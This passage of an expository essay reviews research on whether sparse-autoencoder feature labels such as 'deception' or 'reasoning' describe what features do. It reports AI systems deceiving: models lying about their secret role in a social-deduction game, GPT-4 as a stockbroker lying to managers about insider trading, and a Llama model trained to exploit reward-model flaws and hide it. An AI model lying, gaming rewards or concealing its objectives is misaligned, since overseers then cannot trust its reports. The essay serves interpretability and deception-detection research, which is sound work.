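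A model can meet the "at least once" criterion without lying often. A model that lied in a fifth of its games would have about an 89 percent chance of lying at least once in ten games (1 − 0.8¹⁰). DeLeeuw and colleagues report a rate of 100 percent for the strongest models but only 2 lies in 10 games for Grok 3. They played between 2 and 30 games per model, had no budget for computing, and lost some records when a hosting service closed. They call the findings preliminary.

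The prompt also strongly encourages lying. It begins "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", and the researchers acknowledge that this rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. But for testing feature labels, the reason the model lied doesn't matter much, as long as it did lie.

### The features that stayed silent

For the activation test, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. They searched the features' automatic labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation", and checked whether the matching features were active when the model lied.

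| Label | Activity when the model lied |
|---|---|
| "secrecy in interactions" | reliably active |
| "deception and betrayal" | mostly silent |
| "deception and manipulation" | mostly silent |
| "falsehoods in political speech" | mostly silent |
| "misinformation in news contexts" | mostly silent |

The one reliable feature is weak evidence for a psychological label. The game is about secret roles, and its prompt is full of words like "secret" and "hidden". A feature for the topic of secrecy could be active throughout the game, whether or not the model lied.

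A Liberal could truthfully give the speech that the Leader gives as a lie, including the claim "I am a Liberal." DeLeeuw and colleagues could therefore have the model read the same speech after changing only the prompt, so that it tells the model it is a Liberal. A feature that detects lying should be active for the Leader and inactive for the Liberal, so the second speech would be an almost perfect close negative. They report no such comparison, so even a deception feature that was active in every game would have been hard to interpret.

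It is also puzzling that the features were inactive. The full prompt contains the word "deception" three times, so a feature that tracked mentions of deception should have been active somewhere in it. But Gemma received a shortened version, and the paper doesn't say which tokens the researchers checked. An appendix lists "deception and betrayal" among features that are "consistently flagged", which may only mean that the keyword search kept finding that feature.

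### Steering with deception and with bananas

The researchers then tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE and a dashboard from Goodfire. The dashboard's scale runs from −1, which suppresses a feature as far as possible, to +1. They tried more than 100 features related to deception, scheming, identity, reporting and similar subjects, in the version of the game with snails and slugs.

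Suppressing deception features one at a time did not make the model honest. At most, it changed the wording of the lie or made the answer incoherent. As a comparison, the researchers suppressed a feature labeled "Bananas and banana-related concepts", and the model stopped mentioning bananas.

| Label of the steered feature | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" | −1 or +1 | lied in both cases |
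| "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" | −1 | lied |
| "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" | +1 | incoherent |
| "People falling for deception or trickery" | +1 | could cause lies on prompts that otherwise got honest answers |
| "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" | +1 | admitted guilt in the style of a public apology |

In the last row, a feature with a purely grammatical label brought out confessions, although features labeled for deception had not. One explanation is that raising the feature pushed the model toward the style of official statements, which are often apologies.

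The banana comparison shows that the steering worked, but it isn't a fair test for lying. A model can stop mentioning bananas by avoiding a few words, but to stop lying about its side it has to say something different about itself. An equivalent test would suppress a deception feature and check whether the model stops talking about deception. If it did, the label would be right about the subject matter even though the model kept lying.

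A feature may not represent a topic even if suppressing the feature removes the topic from the model's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's 2024 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. A feature labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently responded to the letters "coff". If they had suppressed it in a conversation about drinks, the result would have looked like good evidence for the coffee label.

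Ronge and colleagues also found that the effect of steering depends heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, so a failure at one setting is weak evidence about a label. Their tests did support some labels, including a psychological one, "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness". That feature was active on words like "grief" and "sorrow", and steering it strongly turned a sentence about summer from happy to sorrowful. But sadness is easier to produce by steering than honesty, because a text can become sad just by using sadder words.

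### Why might the labels have failed?

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that tools relying on automatic labels fail to detect or control deception. They suggest that the labels may be inaccurate or that lying may depend on computations spread over many features, though other explanations of their results are possible.

The labels may accurately describe features that respond to text about deception. Explainers mostly see ordinary documents, in which an author writes that someone lied or cheated. A model has no reason to use such words when it lies. If the feature responds to these words, the label "deception and betrayal" is accurate, and the mistake is to expect the feature to detect the model's own lies.

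Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. The researchers also gave Gemma transcripts from earlier work in which GPT-4, playing an AI stockbroker, lies to its managers about insider trading. Gemma was only reading another model's lies, and most of the deception features were inactive again. That counts against a label like "a character is deceiving someone" as well as against "the model is lying". The features may still respond to explicit talk of deception, which the researchers could check with sentences such as "He deceived his wife for years".

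Their second explanation, that lying is spread over many features, also has some support. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) studied simpler concepts, such as sentiment and tense, and found each one distributed across many features. If lying is similar, suppressing one feature might do very little. In one of DeLeeuw and colleagues' exceptions, suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but also badly damaged the model's writing. They suggest that these features might be both involved in lying and needed for playing the game coherently, but it is just as possible that the model had become too incoherent to lie.

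*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tested whether SAE features together contain information about lies. Classifiers trained on many features of Gemma-2-27B at once could detect lies, though generally no better than classifiers trained on the model's raw activations. The features therefore retain the information, but it may not be in the ones labeled "deception", and the classifiers may be detecting something that usually accompanies lying rather than lying itself.

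In the insider-trading half of their study, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. SAE activations separated the responses that traded from the refusals fairly clearly, but the most useful features had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Financial trading transactions". A trade order contains a quantity, so these features could be responding to orders without representing anything about ethics or deceit. A model can also make an illegal trade without lying about it, so separating trades from refusals isn't the same as detecting lies.

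Another possibility is that the model doesn't treat a false claim in a game as deception. People don't usually call a poker player a liar for bluffing, and this prompt rewards the model only for winning. But at least one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote in its reasoning that "since the system can't verify, you can lie". Gemma's features also did not activate on the stockbroker transcripts, which counts against this explanation because that scenario is not a game. A direct test would compare the features on the same false statement in a game and in an ordinary conversation.

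The evidence seems to fit the first explanation best, and the second could also be true. Both could hold even if the explainer had no bias toward psychological words. "Deception" may be the natural description of the passages it was given, and readers may have added the idea that the model itself is deceiving.

### Using the labels to interpret claims of consciousness

A month later, in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) relied on labels from the same Goodfire SAE to study models' claims of subjective experience. Without mentioning consciousness, they told models to focus on their own focus and keep feeding the output back into the input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any.

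Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models then described an experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials. After prompts about Roman history or consciousness as a concept, or with no preparation, nearly all of them denied having any experience. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which often described an experience after the Roman history prompt and always did without preparation.

The models might simply have been playing a role. To test this, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the same prompt, steered it with features for deception and role-play, and asked whether it was conscious. They published results for individual features with labels such as:

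- "Acts of deception and dishonesty"
- "Tactical deception and misdirection methods"
- "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona"
- "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature"

In the main test, they steered two to four randomly chosen features from the set at once. Llama generated text claiming to be conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials with the features suppressed and in 16 percent of 50 trials with them amplified.

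Berg and colleagues argue that if claims of experience were role-play, amplifying these features should have made such claims more common. They suggest that the models may instead be "roleplaying their denials of experience", because the claims became less common. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

This argument depends on the labels describing how the features affect Llama's behavior. Amplifying the features must make the model more likely to deceive or play a role, and suppressing them must make it more sincere. If the features instead represent text about deception, the result is little evidence about sincerity.

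The printed answers make the second reading plausible. With the features amplified, Llama called itself "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and described its words as "a fabrication of awareness". These denials are also statements about pretending. A feature that made words like "illusion" and "fabrication" more likely could push a model toward saying that its awareness is fake, without making it less sincere. Not every denial used such words, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the features also promote related ideas.

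Berg and colleagues' best evidence for their interpretation comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Llama answered 44 percent of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20 percent with them amplified, and it was more truthful under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. An effect on vocabulary alone would not obviously produce such a broad difference.

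Both figures come from steered models, with no unsteered score for comparison, so amplification may have lowered Llama's score while suppression did nothing for its honesty. A false answer to a trivia question can also be a mistake rather than a lie, and amplifying features for myths and falsehoods as topics might well lead a model to repeat myths. Steering with unrelated features at the same strengths would show how much of the effect depends on the labels. This control is worth running because *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites work in which random features did about as well as trained SAEs on several standard tests, including causal editing.

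Two other controls help narrow down the effect. Steering never led to a claim of experience after the prompts about history and consciousness, or with no preparation. It also had little effect on violent, sexual or self-harm content, which suggests that suppression wasn't simply cancelling Llama's safety training. These controls don't settle whether the effect has to do with honesty.

### The same feature in two experiments

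The feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" appears in both studies. Berg and colleagues found that suppressing it made Llama much more likely to say it was conscious. DeLeeuw and colleagues suppressed it as far as the dashboard allowed, and the same model still lied in the game about being the leader of the slugs. If suppressing the feature generally made Llama more honest, it should have had some effect there.

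The two results may be compatible. Berg and colleagues steered only between −0.6 and +0.6, the range in which Goodfire's features are most stable, while the game experiment used the extremes. The game's instructions also require the model to win, whereas the question about consciousness asks for an honest answer, so a weak push toward honesty could matter in one case and not in the other. But the label did poorly in the game, which is the better test of what the label means because it has a known correct answer and the question about consciousness does not.

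Anyone with access to the SAE could run a fairer comparison by steering the same features at the same strengths on questions where the model knows the answer and has a mild reason to hide it. If suppressing the features made the model answer truthfully, the argument about consciousness would be considerably stronger.

### What readers made of the result

Popular accounts dropped the distinction between a feature's label and its function. The Live Science article *Switching off AI's ability to lie makes it more likely to claim it's conscious* described suppression as removing a capacity to lie. It also attributed the effect to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Berg and colleagues had steered only Llama. A survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the state of ai consciousness research*, restated the argument as a test of what happens when a model becomes "more willing to deceive",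 which assumes that the label describes what the feature does.

The essay *claude and performative uncertainty* describes the steering as turning "the machinery of deception" off and on. It assumes that the result would carry over to Claude, and concludes that Anthropic trained earlier Claude models to lie about their beliefs. It says that nobody outside Anthropic can test this on Claude, and proposes that the company do so.

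In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tried a method that doesn't use deception features to find out whether such denials are sincere. They put about 50 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", to eight open models of up to 120 billion parameters. The models answered yes for humans and no for themselves.

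The researchers then used classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it treats "yes" as the true answer. They had trained these classifiers on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Some training prompts instructed the model to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", so that the classifiers would learn to distinguish what a model says from what it treats as true. The researchers found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

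"Truth" is also a psychological label of a sort, but the researchers chose it before training and checked it against known answers, so it is more trustworthy than a label that an explainer writes after reading a few passages. A classifier could still fail on questions about consciousness, which have no agreed answer to check against.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because Kaiser and Enderby did not use the self-referential prompt and their large Llama model was version 3.1, not 3.3. They also suggest that steering might change what a model believes about itself instead of stopping it from lying. If so, Llama could be sincere both when it denies being conscious before steering and when it claims to be conscious afterwards. Running their classifiers on the steered model would be a natural next step.

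### Features chosen by comparing concealment and confession

Researchers can also look for deception features without reading labels, by comparing activations on deceptive and honest responses to the same prompts. An independent researcher did this in 2026 with a public version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model and to hide this. The training data included 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals this objective and one that confesses it.

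The researcher ran both responses through the model, averaged the activations over each, and fed the averages into an SAE with 65,536 features. With that many features, some will differ by chance, so the researcher set the threshold for significance at 0.05 / 65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. The researcher counted 43 features that met this threshold and were more active on concealment. That count may be slightly too high, since one of the five features given as examples has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold.

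The text that activated these features suggested rather ordinary descriptions. One feature was active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…", and another on responses that open with praise, such as "That's an excellent question", and then avoid answering. A search for "deception" would have found neither. Both are plausible signs of evasion, but an honest assistant routinely uses the same phrases.

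This method avoids the explainer's choice of words but has a similar weakness. Concealing and confessing responses differ in wording as well as in honesty, and the model was reading stored responses, not deciding whether to lie. The researcher partly checked this by running the same texts through the original Llama, which had never learned to hide the objective. For the feature associated with praise, the difference between the two kinds of response was still about half as large (0.020 compared with 0.040), which means much of it came from the texts themselves. A third feature showed almost no difference in the original model, so it is the better candidate for something learned during the training to conceal, but nobody has yet steered with it to see whether it affects what the model hides.

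## "Reasoning" features tested by inserting and removing words

Researchers usually look for "reasoning" features in a similar way, by comparing text in which a model works through a problem step by step with text in which it doesn't. Features that are much more active on the step-by-step text become candidates. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, for example, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared the features of two small models on math problems with and without a prompt to reason in steps.

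The word "reasoning" comes from the researchers who chose the texts, not from an explainer. Tests of these features can therefore show how well a psychological label fits, but not whether explainers tend to write such labels.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started instead by choosing ten words that appear much more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in standard solutions to the same problems. They searched for features active around those words, read through the top 200 by hand, and kept 46 that they described as uncertainty, exploration or reflection. A feature could get one of those descriptions just by being active near "perhaps" or "alternatively".

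Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether words like these are enough to explain "reasoning" features. They inserted the words into text without reasoning and removed them from text with reasoning.

### Three criteria and 100 candidates

Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

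- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** its activation stays about the same when a paraphrase changes the wording or style but not the logic.

For the invented "worried" feature, the sentence "The dog worried the sheep" would test the second criterion, and the example of the man who checks his lock a fifth time would test the third.

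To find candidates, they took 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 general texts from the Pile, each cut to at most 64 tokens. The reasoning came either from s1K, a set of hard math problems with worked solutions, or from a set of more general questions. They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

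The top 100 features in each configuration became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations, which by convention is a medium to large difference, but the two kinds of text still overlapped a lot. In one configuration, the researchers instead ranked features by how often they activated more strongly on a random reasoning text than on a random general one. The top 100 averaged only 67 percent, where chance is 50, so such features hardly meet the first criterion, let alone the others.

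The candidates also depended heavily on the source of the reasoning. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for the math problems were also in the top 100 for the general questions. A feature for reasoning in general should have appeared in both lists.

The short texts may have affected which features ranked highest. A 64-token text has room for a plan, but seldom for trying the plan, failing and switching to another approach.

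### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then inserted some of these tokens into 500 general texts and compared the feature's activations with those on text without insertions. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, such as putting three at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding a two-word or three-word phrase. They classified each feature by the strongest effect.

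The shares in this table are averages over the 14 main configurations, which cover three models, several layers and both sources of reasoning. The lowest and highest shares are in brackets.

| Rise in activation (d) | Class | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven | 44% (23–66%) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 12% (6–16%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 18% (14–25%) |
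| below 0.2, or not significant | context-dependent | 26% (10–55%) |

Ma and colleagues report that inserting a few tokens activated between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates. That range combines the top three classes, including the small effects. If activations are roughly normally distributed, a text with insertions has a higher activation than one without them in 56 percent of random pairs at d = 0.2, and in 71 percent at d = 0.8. A feature in the weakest of the three classes is therefore far from a simple word detector.

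The 22 configurations included three more models and two other ways of ranking the features. In each configuration, between 43 and 96 percent of candidates showed at least a small effect. The result varies a good deal between models, and the Gemma-2 models stood out, with only 1 to 8 percent of their candidates showing a large effect.

Using the strongest of eight effects could inflate these figures, but only slightly. With 500 texts per condition, a feature with no real response should reach 0.2 in at least one of the eight tests less than 1 percent of the time. A more important problem is that the researchers did not insert random tokens for comparison. Any three stray words at the start of a passage might raise some activations, and in the configuration the researchers examined most closely, putting tokens at the start worked best for about 70 percent of features.

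In the same configuration, the candidates' average activation was 417 on general text, 550 after the insertions and 558 on real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144. Inserting a few tokens therefore closed 94 percent of the gap between general text and real reasoning in the average, but only 36 percent in the median. A few features with very high activations probably account for most of the average.

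### Searching for counterexamples and paraphrases

The context-dependent features had passed the insertion test, so Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for other ways to make them fail. They gave Gemini each feature's top tokens and passages, and it proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

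A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation was above half of the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted if its activation was below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds of attempts and stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind. The texts without reasoning serve the same purpose as close negatives, except that Gemini wrote them for this test.

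Across the 14 main configurations, Gemini examined 248 features and classified none as genuine. It also rejected all 126 that it examined in the other eight configurations. The researchers print the results for 20 features of Gemma-3-4B, including these:

| What the feature seems to detect | Text without reasoning that activated it | Reasoning that did not |
|---|---|---|
| "First, I need to" | wiping crumbs off a table | subtracting 1 stamp from 6 |
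| words like "separately" and "individually" | packing china | counting the minutes from 10:30 to noon |
| "to" in phrases such as "need to" | baking a chocolate cake | finding the perimeter of a rectangle |
| nouns such as "process" and "topic" | an editor marking up a paragraph | subtracting 27 from 100 |

In the first row, the feature was about equally active on the crumbs example and on real problem-solving, but a child's subtraction problem written without the phrase "First, I need to" did not activate it. The label "reasoning" doesn't explain either result, while a label naming that phrase explains both.

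Other cases are more debatable. In one text classed as having no reasoning, someone who has to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards come back works out what to do first. In another, a driver tries to figure out which tire looks low. Both people are reasoning, even though no math is involved. A feature active on these texts might deserve the label "planning", which is also psychological.

Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. In one original, the writer plans how to answer a question about the ethics of AI, but the paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest during data collection. A planning feature should be inactive on that sentence. Gemini proposed the patterns, wrote the tests and gave the verdicts, so it could easily miss such problems. People would need to check the texts before anyone relied on the figure of zero.

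The claim that no feature met all three criteria also depends on which features Gemini examined. Gemini did not examine features that had failed the insertion test, even those with only a small effect. It also examined at most 20 features per configuration, which left out 116 of the 364 context-dependent features in the main experiments. A rare genuine feature could have been among them, but after 374 failures in a row, such features are unlikely to be common among the candidates.

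Gemini labeled all 20 features in the printed results as responding to words, phrases or sentence patterns, even though the passages that activated them were full of reasoning. Its instructions asked for a "linguistic or structural pattern", so these labels don't show what it would write without that instruction. Because tests have already shown what activates these features, a researcher could use them for the count of psychological labels proposed earlier, with an ordinary explainer prompt.

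### Why an SAE might keep "wait" and lose the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why SAE features might favor a fixed cue. They model the subject model's activations on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a cue that appears in most reasoning, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps. It points in a random direction in an n-dimensional space, its average squared length is 1, and b sets its strength.

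An SAE has to rebuild h with as little activity as possible. In the model, it chooses feature activations z that minimize

‖h − Wz‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where W contains the cue direction and the n other directions, and λ is the penalty for activity. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild h perfectly. With it, the best solution moves every activation toward zero by λ/2, and any activation smaller than that becomes exactly zero.

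A strong cue easily survives this, because all its strength is in one activation, which falls from a to a − λ/2. The varied part is divided among n activations, each with a typical size of b/√n. As n grows, more of them fall below λ/2 and disappear. The theorem puts an upper bound on the average energy, or squared length, that remains:

remaining energy ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

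Take a penalty of λ = 0.4 and set a and b to 1. Every activation then shrinks by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 0.8² = 64 percent of its energy. For the varied part, u is 1 at 25 dimensions and 2 at 100:

| | Typical size of each activation before shrinking | Energy kept, upper bound | Energy kept, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 1 | – | 64% |
| Varied part, 25 dimensions | 0.2 | 48% | 15% |
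| Varied part, 100 dimensions | 0.1 | 5.4% | 1.2% |

In the proof, the researchers derive a formula for the exact averages, then simplify it to get the bound. They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using a penalty.

The model leaves out most of how a real SAE works. It gives the SAE the right directions from the start, whereas a real one has to learn them. It also spreads the varied part evenly over all n dimensions. A sparse code could represent each piece of reasoning well if it used only a few strong directions, which is the case SAEs are designed for.

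The mathematics also doesn't require v₁ to be a word. If all reasoning shared one abstract direction, that direction could be v₁, and the SAE would keep it just as easily. The theorem shows that sparsity favors what stays constant over what varies. Applying this to reasoning also requires assuming that the constant part is a word like "wait" and that reasoning has no constant part of its own. Ma and colleagues reasonably present the theorem as motivation for their experiments. A more direct test would be to train SAEs with different sparsity penalties on the same activations and check whether a higher penalty produces more token-driven features.

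They acknowledge two other possibilities that their results don't exclude. A feature could respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning, and so fail their criteria without being just a word detector. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, or represented in a way that no single feature captures. Tests of individual features would then fail even if the SAE as a whole contained the information. Similarly, classifiers that use many features can detect lies.

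### Steering can help even if the label is wrong

Some "reasoning" features affect how well a model solves problems. Galichin and colleagues amplified seven features one at a time in a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 53 percent to between 57 and 67 percent. The largest gain, four more problems solved, came from a feature they associate with uncertainty. All seven features were compared with the same baseline, so a baseline score that was low by chance would make all of them look better. In an earlier check of all 46 features on another math test, 9 improved accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or caused a small loss, and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points.

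*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts from vocabulary. It searches for features that make the keywords of a particular reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well each one controls the strategy. Steering with the selected features could move a model from a wrong approach to a right one, and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues got much worse results when they amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B. On AIME, accuracy stayed at 27 percent for one feature and fell to 20 and 10 percent for the other two. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 38 percent to as low as 14. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but a drop that large suggests the steering disrupted the model's answers in general. They used a different model and different features, so their results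 don't refute the gains.

Those gains also don't show that the labels are right. If a feature makes "wait" more likely, the model may write the word and then check its work, because people who write "wait" in its training data often then correct themselves. The model's answers would improve even though the feature represents only the word. To test this, researchers could add "wait" to the model's output without steering and see whether accuracy rises by as much. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple changes of this kind substantially improved scores on the same benchmarks.

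### Features trained on longer passages

An ordinary SAE encodes one token at a time, which may make it more likely to learn features for single words. In September 2026 Wang and colleagues tested whether their chunk-level SAEs, which are trained on longer stretches of text, do better. Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average activation over a stretch, Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation over a neighboring stretch in the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both.

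The researchers searched for features corresponding to five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information). A text can show backtracking without the word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", or use the word for something else, as in "Please wait by the entrance".

A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind of reasoning. The researchers used 400 to choose one feature per SAE and set aside the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's threshold so that the feature was active on at most 5 percent of a set of unrelated documents. For each test passage, the language model then wrote two new passages. One had the same kind of reasoning but none of the cue words, and the other had the same subject and the cue words but no reasoning of that kind.

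Without the cue words, the Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking recognized 66 percent of the passages. The features from the two token-level SAEs recognized under 5 percent, no better than their allowed false-positive rate on unrelated documents. What these two features detected in the original passages apparently depended on the cue words.

For passages with only the cue words, Wang and colleagues report that Mean-Chunk features largely stayed inactive. They also combine both tests into one score, the average of the share of cue-free passages that a feature recognizes and the share of cue-only passages that it rejects. A feature that is always active, or never active, scores 50 percent. Twice the distance from 50 is the difference between how often the features were active on reasoning without cues and on cues without reasoning:

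| SAE | Combined score, five kinds of reasoning | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal (token-level) | 25.9% | −48 |
| BatchTopK (token-level) | 46.6% | −7 |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2–64.0% | +18 to +28 |

Features from the Temporal SAE, which encourages neighboring tokens to have similar codes, were active far more often on the cue words alone than on reasoning without them. But this SAE did best on the original passages, which contained both the cue words and the reasoning, so a researcher who tested only those passages would have chosen the features that depended most on the words.

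Joint-Chunk's scores are clearly better but still far from 100. The test was also harder on the token-level SAEs, because the researchers built it around words that had activated those SAEs' features. They did not look for words that activate the chunk-level features to build a matching test. Inserting each chunk-level feature's own top words into other text, as Ma and colleagues did for ordinary features, would make the comparison fairer.

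Part of the gap also comes from the scoring method. A token-level feature counted as active if it passed its threshold on any token in a passage. When the researchers instead averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token stretches, its backtracking feature's rejection rate on the cue-only passages rose by 24 percentage points, but its recognition rate on the original passages fell by 31 points.

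Even the 66 percent figure concerns recognizing backtracking in finished text. The subject model was reading passages in which someone else changes a plan, so "a character revises a decision" would describe the feature equally well. To find out whether the feature is active when the model abandons its own approach, researchers would have to record the feature's activations while the model solves problems, and compare attempts where the model changes course with those where it doesn't.

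## Emotion labels tested on texts without emotion words

Researchers can remove emotion words from a passage, just as Wang and colleagues removed the cue words for backtracking. A scene in which a man checks his lock a fifth time and then lies awake conveys anxiety without naming it. For *Whether, Not Which* (2026), the clinical psychologist Keeman wrote 96 scenes of this kind. Classifiers trained on six models' activations distinguished them from neutral text almost perfectly. This is the best support yet for a psychological reading of a model's activations, although it comes from trained classifiers and not from SAE features with automatic labels.

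### Three groups of texts

| Texts | Number | Emotion words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword texts | 80 | yes, such as "devastated" or "furious" | an existing crowdsourced collection |
| Vignettes | 96 | no | written by Keeman |
| Neutral texts | 96 | no | the same topics as the vignettes, with nothing emotional happening |

The first two groups cover eight emotions: grief, rage, terror, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. In one grief vignette, a woman sits at a table set for two, with a photo and a small urn across from her. The vignettes contain no emotion words or descriptions of anyone's inner state, and a program that counts emotion words found none in the great majority of them. A feature that responds only to words like "worried" or "devastated" should therefore be inactive on them.

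To separate emotion from topic, Keeman placed each emotion in three settings and wrote four vignettes for each. Grief, for example, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. A feature for death would respond only to the first.

The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Keeman prompted each model to name the emotion and recorded the activations just before the answer.

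### Whether a text is emotional, and which emotion it conveys

Keeman then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something about a text from a model's activations, and evaluated them by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the clarity test. Here, AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random emotional text a higher score than a random neutral one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The probes for emotional and neutral texts scored 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models, and reached that level within the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers. Sorting texts into the eight emotions was harder without emotion words:

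| Model | Keyword texts | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma 9B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Keeman describes this as a loss of 1 to 7 percent, but a small loss in AUROC can mean a larger loss in accuracy. If the scores for the eight emotions were independent and normally distributed, a probe with an AUROC of 0.989 would choose the right emotion about 94 percent of the time, and one with 0.933 only about 74 percent. The missing emotion words may not explain the whole loss, because the two groups of texts also differ in authorship and subject matter.

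Keeman concludes that models detect emotional significance without emotion words but rely partly on those words to identify the emotion. The first finding rules out a label such as "the word 'devastated'" for what the probes detect, but it doesn't yet show that "emotion" is the right label.

### Stakes, style and topic

A perfect score can mean that the two groups of texts differ in some obvious way besides emotion. To check whether the vignettes were simply more vivid, Keeman wrote 24 detailed neutral texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe for the small Llama model classified none of them as emotional, giving them an average probability of 0.04, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes.

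Vividness alone is therefore not enough to activate the probe, but these texts also had no danger, no urgency and nothing at stake for anyone. The probe could be detecting important events in people's lives rather than emotion. Such events would include the vignettes that convey admiration or ecstasy, which harm alone can't explain. It would help to test the probe on urgent events that involve nobody's feelings, such as a dam bursting in an empty valley, and on scenes that convey feeling without an event, such as an old couple reading side by side.

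Another possibility is that the probe may have learned one author's style of writing emotional scenes, since Keeman wrote all the vignettes and had no independent readers rate them. In four of the six models, activations grouped the emotional texts more by whether they were keyword texts or vignettes than by emotion.

Topic is a bigger concern for the eight-way result. With four vignettes per setting, a probe tested on a grief vignette about a death had probably been trained on other grief vignettes about a death. Training on two settings and testing on the third would avoid this overlap. Keeman instead checked whether vignettes for the same emotion had similar activations across settings. None of the 48 comparisons (eight emotions in six models) was significant after correction for multiple tests. The check had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so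 the results are weak evidence either way.

The best evidence that style and topic don't explain the probes' results comes from testing the probes on the group of texts they were not trained on. Probes trained on the keyword texts classified the vignettes by emotion with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94, and probes trained on the vignettes classified the keyword texts with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. One author's habits or a few recurring plots are unlikely to explain scores that high on texts from another source.

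### Words that go with an emotion

Vocabulary is harder to rule out, because a text that avoids the word "grief" can still contain related words such as "urn". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much can be inferred from such words, using static word vectors, which record what other words each word tends to occur near. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story discards their order, so the result can't depend on following the plot.

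The stories covered 12 emotions, and the prompt used to generate them forbade naming the emotion or using a synonym. The averaged vectors still separated each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Classification with these vectors was correct 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for guessing. Even a direction made from the vector for the emotion's name, without any training stories, reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80.

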